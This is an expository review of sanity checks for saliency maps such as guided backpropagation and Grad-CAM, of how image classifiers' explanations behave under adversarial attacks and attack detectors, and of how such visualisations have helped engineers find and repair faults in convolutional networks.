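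Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the pixel values, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Its rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost at once when signs were included. Multiplying by the pixel values explains this, since random numbers multiplied by a photograph of a bird will still look like a bird.

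Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary of the results suggests. Its maps were among the most stable by SSIM, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so an engineer using only that score would have concluded that all three methods failed.

### Permuting the labels

A faulty network in practice has usually learned something wrong, unlike a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues came closer to this situation by training networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, until the networks matched these labels on more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its training set and does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its maps for test images with those of a network trained on the correct labels. This experiment used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

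Gradient maps changed substantially, as did those of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. The areas that Grad-CAM highlighted became more disconnected. Guided maps also changed visibly, but they still looked plausible, with positive values across most of the digit.

That is a serious weakness for an engineer who has only the faulty network and no correct one to compare it with. Shuffling every label is a far more drastic fault than mislabelling one image in ten, so if the maps look reasonable after shuffling, they are unlikely to reveal the milder fault. However, an MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background, so almost any map of it will highlight the digit.

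### The likeness to an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three ImageNet photographs with the maps from several explanation methods. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output. Edges often coincide with an object's outline, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird in a photograph will see a bird in the map and take it as confirmation.

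To show where the edges come from, they analysed a network that applies one filter to the image, passes the result through a ReLU and adds up the whole feature map. For a filter three pixels wide and high, the gradient of this sum $F$ at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} a_{i+p,\,j+q}\; w_{pq}$$

where $w_{pq}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter fires and 0 elsewhere. Inside a uniform area, the filter fires everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel gets the same value. Near an edge, it fires at some positions and not at others, and the value changes.

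The black bar from the first section shows this with an untrained filter whose two weights are picked at random, say 0.7 and −0.2. The gradient is 0.5 at every pixel inside a wide white area and 0 inside a black one. It is −0.2 at the first black pixel after white and 0.7 at the first white pixel after black, so both edges stand out.

In this network, guided backpropagation and the true gradient give the same map, because every ReLU receives a signal of +1 from above and the guided rule has no negative signals to block. The tendency to show edges therefore comes from convolution and the ReLU, and guided backpropagation preserves it in deep networks where the gradient map becomes noisy. A map's resemblance to the output of an edge detector suggests that the map ignores the model but does not prove it, because a classifier that relied on outlines should also produce such a map.

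### Whether the task decides the result

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images may have decided the outcome. An MNIST image contains nothing but the digit, so a random network and a trained one could both respond to it. Even a perfect explanation method might then give them similar maps. Many ImageNet photographs have a single centred object, which could have the same effect.

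They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and it also determines which images the researchers use to compare the maps. To separate the two influences, they propose measuring the effect of training across several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

An ordinary picture of a digit could belong to the task of naming the digit or to a task that Yona and Greenfeld invented, in which a network must tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. On the invented task, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained network clearly differed from those of a random network.

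In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify what had been added, each to 99% accuracy. On the same image, guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

Yona and Greenfeld also combined small ImageNet photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label depending on only one of them. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate, and in the example they show, its guided map had positive values only on the espresso. The maps from a random network and from the ResNet before fine-tuning covered both photographs. Gradient maps behaved the same way in all these comparisons, so they conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer gradient maps to guided maps.

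Their evidence is a set of example pictures without similarity scores, but the pictures differ enough to refute the claim that a guided map depends only on the image. Guided maps may still be unreliable for finding spurious correlations. They depend on the convolutional layers, and fine-tuning can teach those layers to stop detecting baboons. If the convolutional layers had still detected both objects and only the output layer had ignored the baboon, the guided map would probably have shown both. An engineer examining a new classifier does not know which layers discard the information the model does not use.

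### Networks whose guided maps look different

In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) used guided maps to compare ordinary networks with networks trained on adversarial examples. This comparison requires the maps to depend on the weights, so in an appendix they repeated the basic test on ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, each with random weights, ordinary trained weights and adversarially trained weights. The maps differed markedly among the three, and the researchers concluded that the method depends on the parameters. They compared the maps by eye, without similarity scores, and did not randomise the networks step by step.

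They also dispute that a recognisable map from a random network is a sign of a bad method. They point out that an earlier study kept AlexNet's convolutional layers random, trained only the fully connected layers, and still reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%. Random filters evidently preserve useful information about the object, so the maps of random and trained networks should look somewhat alike.

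Itazuri and colleagues saw clear differences between the guided maps of a trained network and a fully random one, while the same comparison on a hand X-ray produced maps that looked the same. Similarity scores cannot explain the conflict, because both comparisons were visual. The choice of image may explain it. Training removes parts of the photograph from a guided map, mainly in the background, and an X-ray of a hand has very little background to remove compared with a photograph of a dog in a garden. This would be the effect that Yona and Greenfeld describe, although nobody in these studies tested it by swapping the images.

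Itazuri and colleagues recommend comparing a network's guided maps with those of a baseline network instead of interpreting each map alone. This is a more modest use than explaining a decision, and the evidence supports it better, but it requires a baseline that differs from the first network in a known way.

### How the scores treat noise and faint detail

The similarity scores have problems of their own. For a window at the same position in two maps, $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

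$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2 + 2\,s_{AB}}{c_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

where $m$ is the average value in the window, $s^2$ the variance, $s_{AB}$ the covariance between the two maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that depend on the range of values.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that if the averages are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected score is lowest when the covariance is zero. The test treats a low score as a good result because it means the map changed with the weights. But two maps of unrelated noise also have zero covariance, so a method that produces random noise would do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage over the smoother guided maps.

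The constants can instead raise the score. With the usual setting for maps scaled from −1 to 1, $c_2$ is 0.0036. If two windows have unrelated values that average zero, a standard deviation of 0.3 in each gives a score of 0.02, correctly indicating almost no similarity, but a standard deviation of 0.01 gives 0.95. When a few pixels are very bright, scaling a map by its largest value can make most of it this faint, and SSIM then rates faint, unrelated areas as nearly identical. This may have raised some of the scores in the 2018 experiments, particularly for methods that leave large areas close to zero.

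Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, divided each map by the square root of its average squared value, as Binder and colleagues had recommended, which gives a few bright pixels less influence on the scale. Guided backpropagation still appeared almost unaffected when they randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the top, so the original scaling was not the main reason for its failure.

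They also tested how much noise in the gradient maps affects the results by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before computing SSIM. The scores of the gradient-based methods rose sharply, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. This confirms that noise had made the gradient look better than it should. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging may not remove all the noise, but on these figures noise accounts for only a small part of the difference between methods.

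### Randomising from the top or from the bottom

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising the layers from the output down, because this leaves the lower layers trained until late in the procedure. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. An accurate map should therefore leave the lake dark in both cases, so the two maps will match there.

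Strongly activated features also tend to remain important. Binder and colleagues considered a unit with random weights that receives some large activations and some small ones. If there are equally many of each and the large ones are at least ten times the small ones, their theorem implies that when the large ones raise the unit's value, the small ones have at most about a 3% chance of raising it at least as much. The parts of the image that most activated the trained lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the output of the random layers too.

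The theorem covers only a single unit. The step from activations to maps has been proved for some methods, including the gradient multiplied by the input, but for guided backpropagation the evidence for it is the observed maps.

Randomising one layer of a residual network may hardly change the model. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 and found that the logits before and after were strongly correlated, because the shortcut connection carried the signal around the random layer. A method that correctly shows little change would then score badly on a test that randomises a single layer.

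These arguments support the guided map as a description of which parts of the image drive the output, even if the output is random, but they do not make it useful for detecting a fault in the upper layers. Hedström and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance as soon as they randomised the output layer. If the guided map correctly stays nearly the same after that, an engineer cannot tell from it that the network has stopped working.

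When randomisation started from the bottom layer instead, the maps of all the methods changed more, and SSIM usually fell faster. The difference was noticeable for guided backpropagation, whose maps had seemed almost independent of the weights in the other order. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly, though. Randomising the first layer also reduced accuracy to chance, so both orders harmed the classifier's predictions equally, but starting from the bottom changed the guided maps more. The premise that the picture stays the same is therefore roughly true when the late layers are randomised but false when the early ones are.

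### What a pass or a failure is worth

Binder and colleagues began their study because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. As well as randomising weights, they blurred up to 30 of the image patches that a map rated highest and recorded how quickly the predicted probability fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, guided backpropagation found influential patches much better than the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, or integrated gradients. A method can therefore fail the randomisation test and still locate pixels that affect the score.

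A method that always found the main object would do well in this comparison, as in Grad-CAM's localisation test, without depending on the trained weights. It included several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation but no edge detector, so it is unclear how much of guided backpropagation's advantage an untrained method could match.

Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should change when the weights change, but they object to ranking methods by the size of the change. They recommend a binary test, which a method passes if randomising the weights has any effect on its map. Guided backpropagation passes by that standard. Hedström and colleagues found at least some change in the maps of every method they tried.

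They also proposed a version of the test that does not measure similarity. It sorts the values in a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is low when most values share a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The score is

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the map after all the weights have become random. They reasoned that a random network should give a less orderly map, so a higher score is better. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this test, reversing the 2018 result.

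The reversal may have little to do with explaining decisions. A random network's guided map contains background that training would have removed, and the extra detail could spread the values over more bins. That would produce a high score even if the map were the same for every class. No method was best across all the networks and datasets, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random numbers. Hedström and colleagues rated the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74.

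The original test remains in use despite these criticisms. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recommend running it for any method applied to images, and call it necessary but not sufficient. Citing the 2018 study, they list guided backpropagation as failing both the weight and the label test, but note that results vary with the implementation, architecture and dataset. They also say that if a method fails, its maps do not depend on what the model has learned. That is too strong for guided backpropagation, because its maps do change in tests on other tasks and when randomisation starts from the bottom.

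Passing the test is weak evidence that an explanation is right. Random noise passes it, and so would a method that used the weights only to choose a random pattern. A map can also change with the weights when the network's output stays the same. Suppose one network computes $\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$ and another computes $3\max(0,x_1) - 2\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2)$. Both give the same output for every image. For an image with two positive pixels, the gradient is (1, 1) in both networks, but the guided map is (1, 1) for the first and (3, 1) for the second, because the guided rule discards the term with the negative weight. Sarpong and Commey's comparison of methods lists guided backpropagation as lacking implementation invariance, the property that networks with identical behaviour get identical maps.

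Randomising a whole network damages it far more than most faults an engineer will meet, so a map that changes when the network is randomised may still look the same when a tenth of the training labels are wrong. An engineer who suspects a particular fault learns more by creating that fault in a copy of the network and checking whether the maps change.

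## What the pictures show where a classifier is unstable

Unlike the randomisation test, an adversarial attack leaves the classifier's weights fixed. It changes the image by an amount too small to see, and the classifier's answer flips. Researchers who compared guided backpropagation's pictures before and after such an attack got conflicting results. Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, found that the pictures change consistently enough for a program to detect the attack from them. Nie and colleagues found that the pictures hardly change.

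### Pockets that random noise misses

Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, which are hard to find by randomly sampling around a photograph. Two of their small digit classifiers misclassified every training image after alterations averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in either network. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused the two networks to misclassify only 5% and 4.3% of the images.

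The fast gradient sign method, which produced many of the altered images in the studies below, uses the gradient to find such a pocket in one step. The alteration is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,\ell)\big)$$

where $J$ is the classifier's error on image $x$ with correct label $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Every number in the image moves by $\epsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the error. To a first approximation, the error rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the gradients' absolute values, with no cancellation.

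If the signs were random, most of the effects would cancel. With $n$ gradients of equal size, the deliberate alteration has about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of a typical random one, or about 388 times for a colour image of VGG's input size. A pocket can therefore lie very close to a photograph without random noise ever reaching it.

### Detecting attacks from feature response maps

Amirian and colleagues used VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. They made a feature response map for each image by guided backpropagation from the last convolutional layer. In all their experiments, the map of an attacked image spread over more of the picture than the map of the original. They took this to mean that the network's focus had changed, and that it classifies images correctly when it focuses on the right region.

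To measure the spread, they converted each map to greyscale and computed the local spatial entropy of every patch of three by three pixels, followed by the average over all $K$ patches:

$$S_k = -\sum_i\sum_j h_k(i,j)\,\log_2 h_k(i,j), \qquad \bar S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k S_k$$

where $h_k$ is the normalised histogram of patch $k$. On the usual reading of this formula, a patch of nine identical greys has an entropy of 0, and a patch of nine different greys has an entropy of $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17. The detector compares $\bar S$ with a threshold and treats high values as attacks. It has no other parts and leaves the classifier unchanged.

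They tested it on ImageNet validation images with five kinds of attack: the fast gradient sign method, a similar one-step attack, a search for a single influential pixel, DeepFool (which steps towards the nearest class boundary), and the boundary attack (which starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original).

| Attack | Images | Attacks that changed the label | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
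|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 50,014 | 92.5% | 95.4% | 97.4% |
| One-step gradient | 50,014 | 49.9% | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| Single pixel | 50,014 | 62.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| DeepFool | 47,858 | 60.6% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| Boundary attack | 4,013 | 94.0% | 93.4% | 96.0% |

The average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.990. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Even so, if attacks were as rare as one image in a thousand, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one.

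Amirian and colleagues suggest that the detector is more sensitive to attacks that shift the classifier's confidence further. The fast gradient sign method fits this pattern, but the detector caught DeepFool slightly more often than the boundary attack, which shifted the confidence more.

It is unclear whether the detection rates include the many attacks that failed to change the label. The one-step gradient attack caused only 49.9% of its images to be misclassified, yet its detection rate was 92.2%. If that rate includes failed attacks, the detector must have flagged at least 84% of the images on which the attack failed. The entropy would then be responding mainly to the alteration of the image, whether or not the classifier's answer changed.

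One of the clean images, a photograph of a submarine, had a map already concentrated on a background object. Amirian and colleagues concluded that the network based its decision on that object, which made the image a good candidate for an attack. This is a plausible lead for an engineer, since a classifier that relies on the background has a fault even if nobody attacks it. But a feature response map shows everything the layer detected, regardless of its effect on the class score. An engineer could test the idea directly by covering the object and checking whether the score for "submarine" falls.

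In preliminary experiments with two classes (cats and dogs) and three classes (types of car), successful attacks required changes that a person could see. Amirian and colleagues suggest that when a classifier has few classes, an attacker has fewer wrong classes close to the original image to aim for. These experiments are limited evidence that such classifiers are harder to attack, because the examples shown come from one attack method, DeepFool. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem, described in the first section, also shows that small changes can be enough to fool two-class networks, although it concerns untrained ones.

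### The panda whose map stayed the same

Nie and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to make VGG-16 classify a photograph of a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat that soldiers wear. The attack barely changed the photograph, but it changed the network's answer and the states of some of its ReLUs. The researchers therefore expected a visualisation that explains the decision to change drastically, and one that mostly redraws the photograph to stay almost the same. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps remained almost the same.

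The choice of starting layer may explain part of the disagreement with Amirian and colleagues. Nie and colleagues started the backward pass from a class logit, so the activations affect the guided map only by determining which ReLUs are on and which position in each pooling window has the largest value. Amirian and colleagues started from the activations of the last convolutional layer, so the strength of each activation affects the map directly. An attack that strengthens some activations and weakens others, but switches few units on or off, can therefore change the feature response map and leave the logit's map nearly intact.

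Another difference is that Nie and colleagues compared the panda's maps by eye, while Amirian and colleagues' detector used entropy, which can change when nobody would see a difference. Entropy depends on how many different greys a patch contains, not on how far apart they are. On a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), nine pixels with the values 0 to 8 look uniformly black, yet their entropy is 3.17, the same as for nine greys spread evenly from black to white. A map like the panda's could therefore look unchanged and still set off the detector. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Amirian and colleagues also saw the maps become broader.

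Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, argue that rescaling the maps for display hides information about the class. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs that often contain objects from several labelled classes, and made guided maps for pairs of classes present in the same image. Almost the same pixels were positive in both maps, but their average values before rescaling differed by up to 80%.

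A difference in averages does not show which pixels matter for which class. For example, the guided maps (1, 0) and (2, 0) from the earlier two-pixel network have different averages but are identical after each is divided by its sum.

Gu and Tresp's method therefore depends on what remains after this division. For each colour channel, they compute

$$D^k = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{s^k}{|s^k|} - \frac{s^m}{|s^m|}\right)$$

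where $s^k$ and $s^m$ are the guided maps for classes $k$ and $m$, and $|s|$ is the sum of a map's values in that channel. For a photograph of a vulture, the result highlighted the bird's head when the image was clean and when an attack had failed. After a successful attack, which changed the answer to "kite", it highlighted the wings. The ordinary guided maps showed the same features in every case.

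Subtracting two almost identical maps magnifies small differences, some of which may be noise. Gu and Tresp's better evidence is a test on attacked images in which they altered the pixels that each method rated highest. Altering the pixels rated highest by their own method restored more of the classifier's accuracy than altering those rated highest by the other methods. The subtraction therefore seems to find some pixels that the attack depends on but the ordinary guided map does not show.

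### Whether the entropy measures focus or texture

The maps may be broader because of the texture of the alteration, not because the network is using different parts of the image. An adversarial alteration is often a fine pattern over the whole image, including areas such as clear sky where few filters were active before. If the pattern activates edge-detecting filters there, a method that partly reproduces its input will reproduce the pattern too. The map will then cover more of the image and have higher entropy, even if those areas do not contribute to the misclassification.

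The single-pixel attack is hard to explain this way, because changing one pixel adds no texture to the rest of the image. The pixel directly affects only nine of the overlapping patches, far too few to shift the average, so the change must have spread through the network. But it could spread without redirecting anything that could reasonably be called "focus". The 91.7% detection rate is also high for such a small change, so it is worth checking that the software stored and rounded the clean and attacked images in the same way.

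Testing the detector on harmless noise of equal size would help decide between these explanations. An engineer could make this noise by taking the alteration from the fast gradient sign method and shuffling its signs among the pixels. Each number in the image would still change by $\epsilon$, but the classifier's label would rarely change. If the detector flagged these images as often as the attacked ones, it would be detecting noise. If it did not flag them, the broader maps would be related to how the attack affects the network. The engineer could also check whether the maps contribute anything by computing the same entropy on the photographs themselves, which would take less computation.

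Amirian and colleagues report no test with harmless noise. Gu and Tresp's comparison of failed and successful attacks is close to such a test, but they did not measure entropy, and their maps started from class logits. In *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) used random noise of equal size as a control, but they studied the network's activations rather than guided maps.

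### Following the activations through the network

A guided map shows the effect of an attack only after a backward pass that discards much of the signal. Comparing the activations themselves can show where in the network the clean and attacked images part. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a tool for this, AEVis, which Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, extended in a longer paper of the same title. AEVis looks for a small set of feature maps that is enough to preserve the network's prediction:

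$$F_{opt} = \arg\min_{F_s \subseteq F}\; \big(p(x) - p(x;F_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|F_s|$$

where $F$ contains all the feature maps, $p(x)$ is the prediction for image $x$, $p(x;F_s)$ is the prediction using only the feature maps in $F_s$, and $\lambda$ penalises large sets. To find out what a feature map responds to, the 2018 paper covered small patches of an image one at a time and recorded which ones changed the activation.

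ResNet-101 correctly classified 96.3% of the clean images and 0.9% of the attacked ones. An expert in adversarial attacks used AEVis to study a photograph of a panda that the network had classified as a guenon monkey. In the early layers, the activations for clean and attacked pandas were almost identical. They diverged sharply at a later layer, and their similarity kept falling towards zero.

In the 2018 analysis, a feature map that detected the panda's black ear responded to the clean image but not to the attacked one. Another feature map detected a monkey's face in the top right corner of the attacked image, where a dark strip ran between two bright ones. Cao and colleagues traced both effects to earlier layers, where the alteration had weakened the response to the ear's outline and caused a feature map for animal eyes to respond in the top right corner. The apparent eye and the dark strip,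 which resembled a nose, were arranged like a monkey's face. The strip was also in the clean photograph, but the network had not detected a face there.

This account is much more specific than a guided map, but it depends on one expert's interpretation of selected feature maps, for an image the expert also chose. A stronger test would restore the ear's activation, or suppress the eye's, and check whether the classification returned to "panda". The explanation for the same attacked panda was different in another network, VGG-16, which classified it as a beagle, apparently because a feature map for the dog's black nose responded to the panda's black ear.

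Cao and colleagues' own measurements suggest that such a tidy sequence is unusual. They counted how often an attacked image's set of feature maps moved steadily away from the original's and towards that of an image from the wrong class over the last eight layers. When the comparison used the most similar image from the wrong class, this happened for about 4% of attacked images across 100 classes, compared with about 1% for an earlier method. The criterion is strict, since movement the other way at a single layer counts as a failure.

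The sets of feature maps are not unique either, because different feature maps can detect the same thing. Cao and colleagues found two equally good sets for one picture of a deer. They added a term that favours sets shared between images, which makes comparisons more stable but also builds in some similarity. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that the randomness may lead to unstable interpretations. They avoid this by examining every feature map in the last convolutional layer, but that layer alone cannot show where the divergence began.

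Gebhart and colleagues studied the whole pattern of activity by treating the network as a graph in which each connection's strength is the absolute value of its weight times the incoming activation. They added the connections one at a time, strongest first, and recorded which connected groups formed and how long each lasted before merging into another. In four tests on images of digits and clothing, a simple classifier trained on these groups identified the original class of 70% to 83% of the attacked images, all of which the networks had misclassified.

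Depending on the network, 80% to 100% of attacks added connections to the pattern. But the new connections did not match those that clean images of the wrong class produced. Gebhart and colleagues concluded that an attack alters the activity caused by the original image and does not add the structure of the target class. Random noise of equal size affected the pattern differently, so the direction of the change to the image mattered as well as its size.

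Both accounts are compatible with an attack that mostly redirects existing features, although the monkey's eye seems to contradict this. The feature map in that example detected the eyes of various animals, so its response was not specific to monkeys. The dark strip and the black ear were also in the original photograph, and they counted towards a different class after the attack. Gebhart and colleagues used much smaller networks, including an AlexNet variant for CIFAR-10, so ResNet-101 might still behave differently.

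Comparing activations layer by layer helps an engineer distinguish the two kinds of unstable region described in the first section. If the original and altered images' activations stay close until the last layer, the original image probably already lay near a class boundary. If they diverge steadily, the layers are amplifying the alteration. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles* (Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich, 2021) makes this comparison easier by reducing each layer's activations to one number per image. Images with similar activations get similar numbers, so when each image's numbers are plotted as a line across the layers, the attacked image's line separates from the original's where their activations diverge. One number cannot preserve all the distances in a layer, so the engineer still needs to check the divergence in the full activations.

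### Guided maps of adversarially trained networks

Training on adversarial examples makes a network more stable, and guided maps have helped show what else changes. Itazuri and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch several times, both in the ordinary way and on images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training reduced average accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 75.84% to 71.52%. The adversarially trained network resisted a stronger, many-step attack 81.25% of the time, compared with 0.78% for the ordinary network.

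The guided backpropagation maps of both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network showed the main object's strong edges. Only the ordinary network's maps also showed fine textures, such as a dog's hair and the pattern in an insect's wing. This suggests that the stable, adversarially trained network relies less on the fine detail that small alterations can most easily change.

Itazuri and colleagues checked the idea without guided maps. They repeatedly applied a median filter, which removes weak edges and keeps strong ones, and the adversarially trained network eventually overtook the ordinary one in accuracy. On images whose textures had been replaced while their outlines remained, it was right 11.08% of the time, against 6.90% for the ordinary network. It did worse than the ordinary network on images with reversed colours, scoring 23.26% against 32.36%, so it was not simply better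 at handling unusual images.

Guided backpropagation's low class sensitivity does little harm here because the comparison is between networks, not classes. Its dependence on early layers may even help, since guided maps best show differences in those layers. The adversarially trained network's first-layer filters had smaller values, which made them less responsive to weak edges. The maps suggested a hypothesis about texture, which the accuracy tests supported.

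### When the explanation changes but the label does not

An explanation can also be unstable when the prediction is not. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an interpretation fragile if an image has a visually indistinguishable neighbour with the same predicted label and a substantially different explanation. They searched for such neighbours by solving

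$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{D}\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same label}$$

where $I(x)$ is the explanation of image $x$, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two explanations differ, and the limit means that no number in the image changes by more than $\epsilon$. One version of the search reduced the importance of the pixels that had been rated highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrated the map on a region chosen in advance.

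Ghorbani and colleagues tested gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly. All three methods could give very different maps for images that looked the same and kept the same predicted label. As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues also randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by $\epsilon$, the same kind of control that the entropy detector needs.

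A two-pixel network shows how the gradient can change sharply when the score barely changes. Suppose the score is $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2)$, which equals the larger pixel if neither is negative. For the image (0.50, 0.49), the gradient is (1, 0). Raising the second pixel by 0.02 increases the score only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the gradient becomes (0, 1). The image has crossed a bend in the score function without coming near a class boundary.

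The maps before and after the change are both correct, because the network depends on a different pixel after the change. A fragile map therefore doesn't always mean that the explanation method is flawed.

Guided backpropagation gives the same two maps in this example because all the backward signals reaching the ReLUs are positive. It can therefore have the same problem. In wide networks, its maps should be steadier because they tend to reproduce the image, but Ghorbani and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation. In a smaller experiment, their search also succeeded against deep Taylor decomposition, one of the methods whose maps barely depend on the class, so a method with low class sensitivity can still give unstable maps.

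*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods (2018)* found that adding Gaussian noise to images of handwritten digits was enough to change the explanations considerably, even though the predicted probability barely moved. The change was sometimes dramatic for occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, and for LIME, which fits a simple model to many altered copies of the image.

An engineer who compares an image with a slightly altered copy can therefore get four different results:

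| | The map stays much the same | The map changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The label stays the same** | No sign of instability | The explanation is unstable, because of the method or because the network has switched to other features |
| **The label changes** | The prediction is unstable, and the map does not show why | The prediction is unstable, and the map may help to show why |

Nie and colleagues' guided maps of the panda belong in the bottom left cell and their gradient maps in the bottom right. But a gradient map that changes when the label flips is weak evidence about the cause, since it can also change when the label does not. The engineer first needs to know how much the map changes under alterations of the same size that leave the label unchanged.

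Fragile explanations are also a concern for Amirian and colleagues' detector. The five attacks in their test were designed only to change the label, not to keep the map's entropy low. Gu and Tresp acknowledge the same limitation in their own method, since they assume that the attacker does not know about it. They cite Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) as evidence that an attacker can manipulate explanation maps. Before relying on such a detector, an engineer would need to test it against attacks designed to change the label while keeping the map's entropy low.

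## How well the pictures help people find faults

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) defines debugging a deep learning model as identifying and fixing errors in its architecture, behaviour or training data. Producing a picture that only makes a classifier look sensible does not meet this definition. An engineer reading a published case should therefore ask which fault the researchers found, what they changed and whether the classifier improved.

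### A repaired architecture

Zeiler and Fergus repaired AlexNet after examining pictures of its first two layers. They displayed the first layer's filters directly as small images, which is possible because those filters act on pixels, and used the deconvnet for the second layer. The first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between. The pictures of the second layer contained aliasing, which means false patterns that appear when a layer samples an image too sparsely. AlexNet's first layer moved its filters four pixels at a time.

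Stripes that repeat every five pixels can produce such a false pattern. Sampling every fourth pixel gives positions 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and each sample falls one pixel earlier in the stripe pattern than the one before. The samples therefore trace a wave 20 pixels long that isn't in the image. Sampling every second pixel avoids this because it takes more than two samples from each repeat.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the width of the first layer's filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The aliasing disappeared from the pictures, and fewer filters were "dead". On ImageNet's validation images, the top-1 error fell from 40.5% to 38.4% and the top-5 error from 18.1% to 16.5%.

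The pictures may not account for the whole improvement, because the new network also had denser connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers. Simply giving those three layers more feature maps later lowered the first-answer error again, to 37.5%. The pictures of the first layer also showed a few filters dominating the others during training. Zeiler and Fergus limited the size of each filter's weights to prevent this and called the step crucial, but they did not report the error rate without it.

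This fault suited the method well because it lay in the earliest layers, affected many filters at once, and could be found without knowing how the network reached its decision about a particular image. Maps that explain single decisions have been less useful for finding faults, and Spinner and colleagues note the criticism that engineers can barely use them when changing an architecture.

Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the classifier's output as they slid their grey square across photographs. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. An engineer who looked only at the strongest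 activation would have wrongly suspected that the classification depended mainly on the text.

### Explanations without repairs

Other published cases stop at interpreting the pictures. *Deep Learning in the Wild* (Stadelmann, Amirian and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to automate the inspection of balloon catheters, but illustrates guided backpropagation on a public collection of bone and joint X-rays in place of the catheter images. The feature response maps from a VGG-19 network mostly emphasised joints and visible defects, which the researchers took as "strengthening trust in its usefulness". The network had classified all the X-rays shown correctly, and the researchers reported no fault and no change to the network. The maps are also weak grounds for trust, because the guided map of a hand X-ray in the randomisation tests looked the same with trained and random weights.

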